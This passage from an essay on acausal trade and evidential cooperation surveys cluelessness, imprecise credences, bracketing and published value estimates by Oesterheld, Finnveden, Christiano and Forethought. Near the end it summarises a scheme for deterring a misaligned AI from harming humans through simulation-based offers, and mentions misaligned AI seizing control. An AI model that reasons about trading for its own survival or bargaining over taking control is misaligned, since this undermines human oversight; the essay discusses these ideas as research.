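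Hanson's argument is strongest against a simulator who claims unique power over vast numbers of people. It is much weaker against ECL, where Ann's influence isn't unusual. If a million civilisations are all correlated with one another, each has some influence on all the rest.

A simpler remedy is to treat all sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Suppose Ann ignores any chance of 1 in 20 or less. Someone offers to roll a twenty-sided die, pay her a penny if it lands on 1 to 19, and take everything she owns if it lands on 20. She accepts, because she ignores the only way she can lose. If her cut-off were lower, a die with more sides would create the same problem.

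Ann also has to decide which probabilities to compare with the cut-off. If she ignores chances below 1 in 500 and considers Oesterheld's balls one at a time, she concludes that none of them is blue, although about a thousand almost certainly are. She would do better to apply the cut-off to the chance that a deal produces any benefit. In the example with four shared conditions, that chance was 1.5 per cent, so she could consider ECL even with a cut-off of 1 per cent. With that cut-off, she would also ignore most of the risks she insures against.

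## When no single estimate can be justified

A cut-off for small probabilities is only useful if Ann has a probability to compare with it. Bostrom's Pascal has one, and he knows that the mugger's payment would be good for him. With many acausal deals, however, Ann's evidence may be too limited to show whether the expected payoff is positive or negative. Ignoring small probabilities doesn't help her then, because none of the probabilities has to be small.

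A mild case of this came up when she could only narrow her credence that she values distant places to between 10 and 60 per cent, so her expected gain could be anywhere from −6 to +14 units.

### Imprecise credences and cluelessness

Philosophers often model this state of mind with imprecise credences, which are sets of probabilities rather than single ones. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues argue in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025) that when evidence is poor, any single number is arbitrary, and the set of all probabilities compatible with the evidence represents that evidence better. On their account, one option is better than another only if its expected value is at least as high on every probability in the set, and higher on at least one. If joining a deal has a higher expected value than declining on some of the probabilities and a lower one on others, neither option is better and Ann may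 choose either.

This differs from indifference. If Ann were indifferent, an extra unit for joining would be enough to make her join. But if her expected gain is somewhere between −6 and +14, an extra unit moves the range to between −5 and +15, and she still can't say whether to join.

Cluelessness is sometimes harmless. Whether Ann walks to work or takes the bus may change who meets whom, and so who is alive in 300 years, but she has no reason to expect better people if she walks. *Consequentialism and cluelessness* defends judging ordinary acts like this by their expected consequences, which it calls the obvious response. The philosopher Hilary Greaves pointed out in 2016 that cases of what she called complex cluelessness are harder. In these cases, we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be better, other reasons to think they would tend to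 be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) applies the idea to a choice between a charity that provides nets to protect children from malaria and one that grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets seem far better, but saving lives also affects population growth, which could speed up economic development or use up scarce resources. In Kollin and colleagues' version, a donor called Ann chooses between nets worth 10 units to a child and a wish worth 1. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30 per cent if Ann pays for the wish, but anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent if she pays for the nets. The expected value is therefore 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the nets. The nets are better only if the chance of resources running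 out when she pays for them is below 36 per cent, and Ann can't tell from her evidence whether it is.

### How doubt about acausal effects spreads

Now suppose Ann is comparing two ordinary acts, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that acausal influence is real. If it isn't, the first act is better by 10²⁰ units. If it is, so many distant choices are linked to hers that the difference could be anything from −5 × 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵¹ units, and she can't narrow it down. Overall, the difference between the acts lies between

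0.1 × (−5 × 10⁵⁰) + 0.9 × 10²⁰ and 0.1 × 10⁵¹ + 0.9 × 10²⁰

or between about −5 × 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰. The ordinary benefit is far too small to affect either end of the range. Ann's doubt about acausal effects has therefore spread to the whole decision, even though neither act has anything to do with trade.

Becoming more confident that acausal influence isn't real hardly helps her, because the ordinary benefit would make the whole range positive only if her credence in acausal influence were below about one in 5 × 10³⁰. The figures are illustrative, but any range that includes zero and is much wider than the ordinary benefit has the same effect.

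The calculation measures both possibilities on one scale, as MacAskill and colleagues do in the evidentialist's wager. Someone who rejects that comparison might still be clueless, depending on how they handle uncertainty about decision theories. Ann knows which act the acausal effects favour in the wager, but she doesn't know that here, so the size of the effects only makes her more uncertain.

### Whether this is a special problem for ECL

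A critic might argue that nobody should act on ECL because, in a large universe, Ann may have acausal influence over things she doesn't understand. These effects could be good or bad and of any size, so they might make an apparently good deal harmful. Defenders of ECL call this a valid concern, but reply that such effects exist whether or not she considers them. If she ignores ECL and works to improve the lives of farm animals, her choice is still evidence about what similar agents do elsewhere, and it would be odd to think that her acausal effects average out to zero just because she isn't thinking about them.

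The reply is right that Ann can't escape the problem by ignoring it, but the fact that other acts face the same difficulty gives her no reason to join a deal. The reply also overlooks that helping farm animals has benefits she can foresee, apart from any acausal effects. In an acausal deal, she can foresee what she gives up, but all the benefits are effects she is unsure about. If she found a justified way to set aside the effects she is clueless about, she would still have a reason to help the animals but might have none to join the deal.

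Another objection is that Ann should bet against acausal influence. If it is real, she is clueless and has no reason to prefer any act, so she might as well assume that it isn't and compare acts in the usual way. Defenders of ECL are uncomfortable with this bet, and they suspect that anyone who always assumes the world is one where she isn't clueless will have to make many more bets that seem just as uncomfortable.

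A medical example supports them. Suppose a doctor thinks her patient has a 90 per cent chance of having a mild illness, which a certain drug would shorten by a day. There is a 10 per cent chance that he instead has a rare disease, in which case the drug might save his life or kill him, and she has no idea which. If she assumed that she was in the case where she can predict the drug's effect, she would prescribe it, but most doctors would not.

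Still, the bet is less reckless than it sounds, because the rule for imprecise credences lets Ann choose either act when she is clueless. A single bet of this kind therefore never leads her to an act that the rule forbids. The bet gives her a way to choose, but it can't show that the act it favours is better. It also fits badly with the evidentialist's wager, since someone who follows EDT because its stakes are so high can't easily justify ignoring it when those stakes are hard to assess.

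### Possibilities nobody has thought of

So far Ann has been able to list the possibilities, even if she can't assign them probabilities. Anthony DiGiovanni's work on unawareness concerns possibilities that an agent has not thought of, or can describe only too vaguely to judge how good they would be. Suppose the people of Aster have thought about acausal trade but never about threats. They would see seeking out partners as an opportunity. Once they thought of threats, they would have to consider whether seeking partners attracts threats, and their estimate of the policy's value might go from positive to negative. They can't know how many ideas like this they are still missing.

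DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends expected value to such cases. An agent evaluates each option under every plausible way of filling in what it doesn't know, so it gets a range instead of a number. It can justify preferring one option only if that option does better under all of them. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument in three premises:

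1. To prefer an act on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that idealised versions of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any act is too coarse.

He concludes that impartial concern for everyone's welfare never justifies preferring one act to another. His examples of things we understand too poorly to trust our intuitions about include interactions with other universes, superintelligence, and civilisation after space colonisation.

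The argument applies to people who care about everyone everywhere, or who at least have very far-reaching values. Someone who cares only about her own town can largely ignore it. But Ann gains from an acausal deal only if she cares about distant places, so the people with the most to gain from these deals are also among those the argument affects most.

DiGiovanni rejects the reply that the considerations we haven't thought of cancel out, arguing that not knowing which way they point is no reason to assume an exact balance. When Ann discovers a new consideration, it should also change what she expects of those she hasn't discovered, and she has no reason to think they will remain balanced. If she can describe 80 per cent of the possibilities and expects a deal to be worth an average of 5 units across them, they contribute 4 units to the total. An average of −20 across the other 20 per cent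 would bring the total to zero. Twenty units is very little where the stakes may be astronomical, so the unknown considerations would have to balance almost perfectly for her to be sure whether the total is positive or negative. The 20 per cent is also arbitrary. Kollin and colleagues cite philosophers of science who see no principled way to assign a probability to everything one hasn't thought of.

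This also makes commitments harder to justify. The Effective Altruism Foundation points out that bounded agents can't consider every possible hypothesis, and that a rational agent may hesitate to bind itself to a policy if it suspects its model of the world is flawed. An agent could start with an incomplete list of hypotheses and add to it later, but the foundation knew of no decision theory that accounted for such additions. Acausal deals often rely on commitments, including the general commitment to benefit the combined values of everyone who cooperates. To make that commitment, Ann would have to rule out changing her mind about a subject she should expect to learn much more about.

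*A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) proposes, on pragmatic grounds, that we may as well assume the argument for cluelessness is wrong, since if it is right, we have no good reason to choose one act over another. The essay also gives DiGiovanni's answer that people have other reasons for acting, such as rules against dishonesty and virtues like compassion. If impartial reasons favour nothing, we should act on these other reasons, and someone who pretends not to be clueless may act against them. This is a good answer as long as the other reasons bear on the choice. Compassion might move Ann to help a neighbour, but it is less clear whether it favours a deal with a civilisation she knows nothing about.

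### Setting aside the effects one is clueless about

Most people would choose the malaria nets however uncertain they were about the distant future. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this intuition into a rule, which they call bracketing. In the simplest version, Ann ignores each beneficiary for whom she can't say which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. This leads her to choose the nets, but in other cases it can lead her to choose an option that is certain to be worse overall.

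Their counterexample has three beneficiaries and an event whose probability is completely unknown. Option A always gives the first beneficiary 1 unit, and gives 10 units to the second if the event happens or to the third if it doesn't. Option B gives the first nothing, and gives 20 units to the third if the event happens or to the second if it doesn't. Ann can't say which option is better for the second beneficiary or for the third. If she sets those two beneficiaries aside, she chooses A because it is better for the first, even though A always produces 11 units in total and B always produces 20.

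They therefore prefer a version based on groups. Ann finds the groups for which she can tell which option is better in total, and keeps those that she couldn't enlarge without becoming clueless. If the same option is better for all of these groups, she chooses it. If not, the rule doesn't settle the choice. In the counterexample, the largest group is all three beneficiaries, so she chooses B. In the charity case, it is the two children, so she chooses the nets.

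The paper applies bracketing to the far future and doesn't discuss acausal effects, but the rule extends to them easily. Suppose that if Ann joins a deal, her own world loses 10 units. The deal also affects her partners' world, and it affects everywhere else by anything from −100 to +100 units. If she counted all these effects, she would be clueless in all three cases below. Each range measures the effect by her own values.

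| Effect on the partners' world | Largest groups that Ann can judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 40 units | Both worlds together, which gain | Join |
| 5 to 40 units | Her own world, which loses, and the partners' world, which gains | None |
| −20 to 40 units | Her own world, which loses | Decline |

So bracketing doesn't rule out acausal deals, but Ann needs to identify a set of partners whose contribution definitely exceeds what she gives up. She can rarely be that confident about anyone except near-copies, who have little to trade.

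The verdict can also depend on how she divides the beneficiaries. If she counted individuals instead of worlds, she would have to compare people who exist only if she joins with people who exist only if she declines. For this reason, Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions of space and time may work better.

Bracketing can also rank three options in a circle, because Ann may set aside different beneficiaries when she compares different pairs. This could lead her through a series of choices that leaves her worse off, so Kollin and colleagues propose a version that compares whole plans, after discarding any plan she would have reason to abandon partway through. They aren't confident that this version is best. It might not recommend gathering information that would change which effects she can assess, and a prospective acausal trader would especially need such information.

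They briefly suggest that an agent might set aside possible states of the world instead of beneficiaries. Ann could then set aside the possibility that acausal influence is real and act on the ordinary benefit of 10²⁰ units. But this amounts to betting that she isn't clueless, and the same method would lead the doctor to prescribe the drug.

### The case for acting on a best guess

Many people think Ann should instead settle on a single estimate and act on it. Soares and others argue that she has to do something, so she can't treat her options as incomparable. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give her an impartial reason for her choice. She could pick at random, or go by her other values.

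Another argument is that without a single estimate, Ann can lose units and get nothing in return. Suppose she has 10 units and can't say whether a place in a deal is better or worse than 10 units, or than 9. She may swap her 10 units for the place, and later swap the place for 9 units. With a single estimate she would never make both swaps, because the place can't be worth both at least 10 units and at most 9. Kollin and colleagues reply that she can avoid the loss by planning ahead and rejecting any plan that ends with 9 units when she could have kept 10. This reply seems adequate, as long as she remembers what she started with.

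A puzzle that the philosopher Caspar Hare published in 2010 is more troubling. In one version, a coin toss decides which of two envelopes commits Ann to a deal and which commits her to declining, and the left envelope also contains a dollar. Before she opens either, the left one offers the same chances as the right one plus a dollar, so it seems she should take it. But she is so unsure about the deal that if she could see inside, she would have no preference however the coin had landed, even with the extra dollar. She must either pass up a free dollar or prefer an envelope that she knows she wouldn't prefer with more information. A single estimate would avoid this problem. DiGiovanni replies that such principles don't show whether joining or declining has the better expected consequences. That is true, but the puzzle still counts against treating the two as incomparable.

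Defenders of best guesses also point out that Ann's intuitions only have to be slightly better than chance. If she stands to gain or lose 10⁵⁰ units and picks the better option 51 per cent of the time, she gains 2 × 10⁴⁸ units on average. DiGiovanni answers that we have no direct evidence that our intuitions about total consequences track the truth. They might reflect biases, such as a tendency to think of possibilities that interest us. If Ann can only say that she is right between 48 and 52 per cent of the time, her average gain is somewhere between −4 × 10⁴⁸ and 4 × 10⁴⁸ units, and she is clueless again. His answer is especially convincing for acausal deals, because nobody learns how such a deal turned out.

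Richard Ngo raises an objection that is harder to answer. Bounded agents lack precise models even of everyday problems, and always overlook some possibilities, yet we don't consider ourselves clueless about what to have for lunch. DiGiovanni's reply is that we become clueless when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This criterion is reasonable, but not every acausal deal meets it. If Ann accepts EDT and plays Hofstadter's game against a near-copy, almost any sensible way of filling in the details favours cooperating. But whether she should make a commitment that affects an unknown number of civilisations in unknown ways depends entirely on how she fills them in.

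Some philosophers accept imprecise credences but think that reasonable ones vary less. Greaves and William MacAskill argue this about efforts to improve the far future. They don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce risks from AI saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident, because such efforts can backfire in many ways. Whoever is right about the far future, Ann has less basis for estimating acausal effects, because she can't trace how her choice would lead to any of them.

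Someone who relies on best guesses can't leave those effects out either because, as DiGiovanni points out, she should account for as many strange considerations as possible. In the earlier example, she would have to choose one number between −5 × 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹ for the acausal effects, and that number would almost certainly decide which act she preferred. The ordinary benefit of 10²⁰ units could change her choice only if her guess fell within about 10²¹ units of zero, roughly one part in 10³⁰ of the range.

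## Published estimates and advice for acting on them

Few people have made numerical estimates for acausal deals, and nearly all of those estimates concern ECL. The most explicit calculation is in Oesterheld's 2017 paper. He offers it only as an illustration, but the later estimates depend on many of the same inputs.

### Oesterheld's example calculation

Oesterheld imagines a group of n agents who all take ECL seriously and all want different things. Each has a selfish option, which produces s units for its own values, and a generous option, which produces g units for each of k agents drawn at random from the group. He assumes that the agents' choices are perfectly correlated, and that whatever benefits one agent's values makes no difference to anyone else's. If Ann belongs to the group, she can reason as follows:

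1. If she chooses the selfish option, so does everyone else. What the others produce is worth nothing to her, so she gets s units.
2. If she chooses the generous option, so does everyone else, and the group makes n rounds of gifts.
3. In each round, the chance that she is one of the k recipients is k/n.
4. She therefore expects n × (k/n) × g units, which is kg.
5. She should be generous if kg is greater than s.

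The size of the group cancels out, because a larger group makes more gifts but has more members to share them. If k is 1, Ann should help a stranger whenever she can do more for the stranger's values than for her own. Oesterheld concludes that a cooperator gives her own values no priority over those of other cooperators.

Suppose the selfish option is worth 10 units and the generous option gives 30 units to one recipient. Under Oesterheld's assumption of exact symmetry, Ann expects 30 units from being generous, a net gain of 20. But he calls that assumption unrealistic and expects most real correlations to be weak. If Ann's generosity makes each of the others only 10 percentage points more likely to be generous, she expects an extra 3 units for the 10 she gives up, a net loss of 7. She breaks even at an increase of about 33 percentage points.

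A larger group doesn't help, since n still cancels out. It would help if many of the agents shared Ann's values and were just as weakly correlated with her, because her losses would then shrink by the same factor as her gains, as they do in Treutlein's model. Raising k can also make up for a weak correlation. If one generous act benefits a thousand agents, Ann expects 3,000 units even at 10 percentage points.

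### What ECL is worth to one person's values

Oesterheld has also estimated what ECL is worth to him. He says he would be indifferent between two universes. In one, everyone in a decision situation like his acts on ECL, whatever their values. In the other, nobody in that situation does, but those who share his values have 1.5 to 5 times the resources. He gave this range in conversation, so other people have only his judgement as evidence for it.

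In Treutlein's square-root example, Oesterheld's estimate requires other values to be common among the agents whose choices are linked to his. With two equally common types of agent, the deal raises everyone's utility by 41 per cent, as doubling their resources would. With five equally common types, it would be worth as much as five times the resources. But if there are two types and each agent thinks there is only a 25 per cent chance that another agent is of the other type, the deal is worth at most 11 per cent extra resources. With two types, that chance would have to be about 41 per cent to reach even the bottom of Oesterheld's range.

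### How much more to care about distant civilisations

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden asks how much more accepting ECL should make us care about work done today that might benefit distant civilisations in general. One example is making it less likely that a misaligned AI (one whose values are very different from what its makers intended) would treat aliens badly.

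Let f be the average overlap between our values and those of a random civilisation. Without ECL, a benefit of one unit to a random civilisation is worth f units to us. With ECL, our choice to provide it is also evidence that other civilisations provide similar benefits, some of them to us. Let r be how strongly we correlate with civilisations that don't share our values, relative to those that do. The same benefit is then worth f + r(1 − f), so ECL multiplies its importance by

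1 + r(1 − f)/f

Finnveden bases his estimate of f on guesses. He gives himself a one-third chance of ending up with fairly simple values, which a third of evolved civilisations might share, and a two-thirds chance of ending up with complex ones, in which case he might value benefits to other civilisations a tenth as much as benefits to his own. That makes f about 18 per cent. He says he feels "pretty clueless" about r and picks one third. (One reader noted that a post he cites on r is about correlations with agents who aren't exact copies, and such agents could still share our values.) The formula then gives about 2.5. Finnveden calls the numbers "terrible" and suspects that with much more thought he would end up between 1.5 and 10.

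The table shows what happens to his result if we change one input at a time.

| Overlap in values, f | Relative correlation, r | ECL multiplies importance by | Worth to us of one unit for a random civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1/3 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| 18% | 1/10 | 1.5 | 0.26 |
| 18% | 1 | 5.6 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1/3 | 34 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 1.3 | 0.67 |

The multiplier is largest for people who care least about aliens to begin with. Someone with an overlap of 1 per cent gets a multiplier of 34, but still values a benefit to a random civilisation less than Finnveden does. He says in *Implications of ECL* that his range depends heavily on his intuition that we would care a bit about alien values even without ECL.

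That essay contains several other guesses. One concerns two groups of people on Earth, those who mainly want to create a good future and those who mainly want to prevent suffering. The argument for ECL is much the same for both groups, which suggests that a member's choice is about equally good evidence about both. But the choice may be the best evidence about agents who closely resemble that member, and shared values may be part of the resemblance. Finnveden settles on a relative correlation of at least 10 per cent, which means each group should care at least a tenth as much about the other's values as about its own.

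Finnveden also considers whether ECL makes human extinction less bad, since aliens could settle some of the space we would have used. He estimates that about a third of that space would stay empty without us, so even someone who cared about aliens as much as humans would keep about a third of her reason to want humans to settle it. He would be surprised if ECL gave random alien values more than half the weight of our own. At half weight, she would keep about two-thirds of that reason.

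### The value of answering the questions

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), guessed at the value of research on ECL in emails. He suggested that working out what ECL recommends and building a suitable AI might be 20 per cent as good as building an aligned one, with a reasonable chance that the true figure is close to 0 or 100. He also guessed that this work might be 20 per cent as tractable. Multiplying the two gives 4 per cent. He thought ECL could add value in other ways too, and put the total at 5 to 10 per cent of the value of alignment. To explain the ratio, he imagined one angel revealing all the answers about ECL and another revealing all the answers about alignment.

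Christiano later said that both of his 20 per cent figures seemed too low. If each were 40 per cent, their product would be 16 per cent instead of 4 per cent.

### Why the figures can't be combined

Oesterheld's range is a multiple of resources, Finnveden's is a multiple of how important a certain kind of work already is, and Christiano's is a fraction of the value of solving another problem. Finnveden deliberately leaves out how important the work was before ECL, so a smaller multiplier can go with a larger total. For example, work worth 0.1 per cent as much as alignment would be worth 1 per cent after multiplying by 10, while work worth 10 per cent as much would be worth 15 per cent after multiplying by only 1.5.

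The three estimates also shouldn't be treated as independent measurements that roughly agree, because each rests on one person's intuitions about correlation and values, and all three people take ECL seriously. Others put its practical value near zero. Defenders of ECL report, but disagree with, arguments in unpublished work that agents' options differ too much for ECL to matter in practice. Soto (2024), in *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions*, adds ECL to a model that readers can run with their own numbers. This makes the assumptions explicit, but readers still have to supply the correlations.

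None of these figures covers deterrence. The closest is Matolcsi's offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Besides the ten planets for leaving humans alone, he would give the AI another ten for improvements to Earth that he approves of and its inhabitants don't reject. He would deduct planets in proportion to the number of people killed, but would still give two if the AI permanently left some people alive and free. A simulated AI that wanted only to survive would be certain to survive if it handed power to a successor aligned with humanity. It would have a 50 per cent chance if it only spared people, and at most 25 per cent if it didn't cooperate.

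These terms are what one person, Matolcsi, would offer. To turn them into an estimate, he would also need the probability that an AI accepts and the value of what it would then do. He regards the scheme as a reward, though an AI that wants to survive might see the 25 per cent chance as a penalty. He does not estimate the value of a policy of punishment.

### Forethought's case for shared goods

Forethought published a far larger number in February 2026. It distinguishes goods that only one person values, such as simulations of that person, from goods that many people value for moral reasons, such as civilisations full of flourishing people. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy and value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good. If they act independently, they all make simulations. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of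 something they value a thousandth as much, so each is a thousand times better off.

This follows from Oesterheld's formula if k is a million, g is a thousandth and s is 1. In his example the number of recipients was fixed, so the size of the group made no difference. But a good that everyone values reaches the whole group at once, so k grows with n.

Under ECL, no owner has a reason to free-ride on others whose choices are correlated with hers. Even a dictator who owned every galaxy within reach would have a reason to fund the shared good, because her choices would still be correlated with those of agents elsewhere. Forethought suggests that each dollar she moved to the shared good could be matched by more than $10³⁰ across the multiverse.

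The multiplier is roughly the number of correlated agents who share her moral values, divided by the number who share her personal ones, with each agent weighted by the strength of the correlation. If a trillion agents share her moral values and have a correlation of 1 percentage point with her, while a thousand exact copies also share her personal values, the multiplier is about ten million. With a billion copies, it is only about 11, and someone who valued simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good would keep making simulations. Forethought's authors disagree about how closely personal values are tied to ways of making decisions, and therefore about the size of the multiplier.

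CLR warned against this kind of argument from large numbers. It pointed out that a cooperator with more partners must also divide her attention among more value systems, so the gains don't come from the number of participants. That is a good objection when each partner wants something different, but it applies less to Forethought's argument, because a single good can benefit all the partners who value it. The case for the huge multiplier depends on whether such a good exists. But if everyone already cared only about that good, they would produce it anyway and gain nothing from cooperating.

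Forethought is "massively uncertain" about what people will want in the long run. Its example assumes that each further unit of either good is worth as much as the last. People today behave more as if they reserved a fixed share of their budget for moral causes, which they wouldn't increase however large the multiplier was. They rarely give more when they learn how much good a charity can do per dollar. The shared good might also be worthless or harmful by other people's standards. Forethought's examples include excessive punishment of wrongdoers and huge regions of space left as nature reserves. It adds that a group with a shared goal may be easier to threaten, because an enemy can threaten them with something they all dislike. It still tentatively recommends encouraging ECL.

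### Advice for people who can't calculate

According to CLR, an ideal reasoner would list the values of every cooperator in the multiverse and rank the most promising acts for each of them in every situation a cooperator might be in. It would then predict which acts fallible cooperators would actually choose, and adjust the weights until everyone gained equally. CLR asks its readers not to attempt anything like this.

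It suggests a procedure for humans, which it labels highly speculative. Ann would start with the value systems found on Earth and weight each one by the number and influence of its supporters who take ECL seriously. She would then correct for historical accidents, perhaps using surveys. She would ask those supporters what helps them most, drop projects that harm other cooperators, and give extra weight to anyone who loses out as a result. Finally, she would choose the work she is best placed to do. CLR thinks she cannot compare her abilities with those of distant agents, but can compare them with those of other participants on Earth.

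Ann has reason to ignore unfamiliar alien values, even if doing so may seem ungenerous. Her time is limited, and she can do more for three value systems she knows than for three hundred she has to guess at. If she helps the values she knows, agents elsewhere probably help the values they know, and some of them will know hers.

To keep rare values from being forgotten, CLR suggests leaving some choices to chance. Ann might spend an hour each month thinking about how to help a value system picked at random. But this works only if she would act on an unlikely result. Suppose she promises to devote herself to some obscure cause if a die lands on six five times in a row, a chance of 1 in 7,776. If she wouldn't keep that promise, she has no reason to expect distant agents to keep similar promises to her.

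CLR admits that the procedure might produce no gains once we allow for mistakes. It hopes that honest mistakes would favour each value system about as often as they harm it. That would make the outcome fair, but the wasted effort would still reduce everyone's gains. The advice is more useful for limiting what Ann gives up, because she can tell whether she has twelve hours a year to spare even if she doesn't know what distant agents will do in return.

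CLR also thinks people are less likely to go wrong with priorities that several value systems share than with projects that benefit only someone else's values. Finnveden gives similar advice to rival groups on Earth. Suppose Ann supports one of two factions and works on something both want instead of fighting the other faction. Her faction loses a little influence on Earth. But her choice is evidence that the other faction's supporters on distant planets do the same, so her faction gains influence there and both factions get more of what they both want.

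For now, defenders of ECL recommend actions that many kinds of agents would probably welcome. Their main examples are taking a more pluralistic view of morality and making advanced AI systems cooperative towards other value systems. They would leave the details of any bargain for later.

### Acting now or waiting

Finnveden agrees that most of these questions can wait. Future decision makers should know much more about which values exist elsewhere, and they will have to decide what to do with large parts of the universe, which we don't. For now, he would rather help humanity become a healthy and philosophically competent civilisation, a goal that many people had before they heard of ECL. (Promoting moral reflection serves the same purpose.)

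A commenter on *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* makes a more sceptical case for caution, arguing that we can't derive acausal trade from decision theory because we have no formal solution to decision theory, or even one without obvious serious flaws. The commenter also wouldn't trust a specialist who claimed that acausal trade follows from many plausible theories. The commenter says that nobody in decision theory's first half-century thought updateless choice might be worth investigating, and that people are bad at finding flaws in their favourite philosophical ideas.

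Davidson replied that we don't need to solve ethics to know that murder is wrong. He added that even followers of CDT can trade through simulations, and that acausal trade will happen as long as some powerful agents accept a suitable theory. This is a reasonable argument that some agents will trade, but a weaker one for joining in now, because nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, whereas most decision theorists still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

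Others worry that we could lose the opportunity by waiting. A misaligned AI might take control, or the people who control an aligned one might not want it to consider ECL. An AI with the right values might also make serious errors about such unfamiliar questions. These dangers matter most if views on decision theory don't converge, since we would have little reason to hurry if our successors would reach the same conclusions whatever we did.

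Suppose people acting today have a 20 per cent chance of choosing something their partners want, while better-informed successors would have an 80 per cent chance. Waiting is then better unless there is more than a 75 per cent chance that the successors never try. Neither side in the dispute gives a figure for that chance.

Another argument for acting early is that an agent can lose acausal influence as it learns more. But Finnveden takes this as a reason for caution, and suggests that it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent. He also warns against committing hastily out of a belief that one is in a race. Committing early might protect our influence but might also bind us to a mistake.

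One way to act now while leaving the bargaining to others is to make future AI systems more likely to consider ECL. Defenders of ECL argue that this would itself count as cooperating, because it would put us among the civilisations that seriously try, and each of those can benefit from the ones that succeed even if its own attempt fails. If one in ten succeeds, and each success yields an average of 50 units in total for the civilisations that tried, then each can expect 5 units. A half-hearted attempt would not be enough, because it would be evidence that the others are half-hearted too. Even a serious attempt might take effort away from alignment, and it is hard to tell which changes to an AI that may turn out misaligned would do more good than harm.
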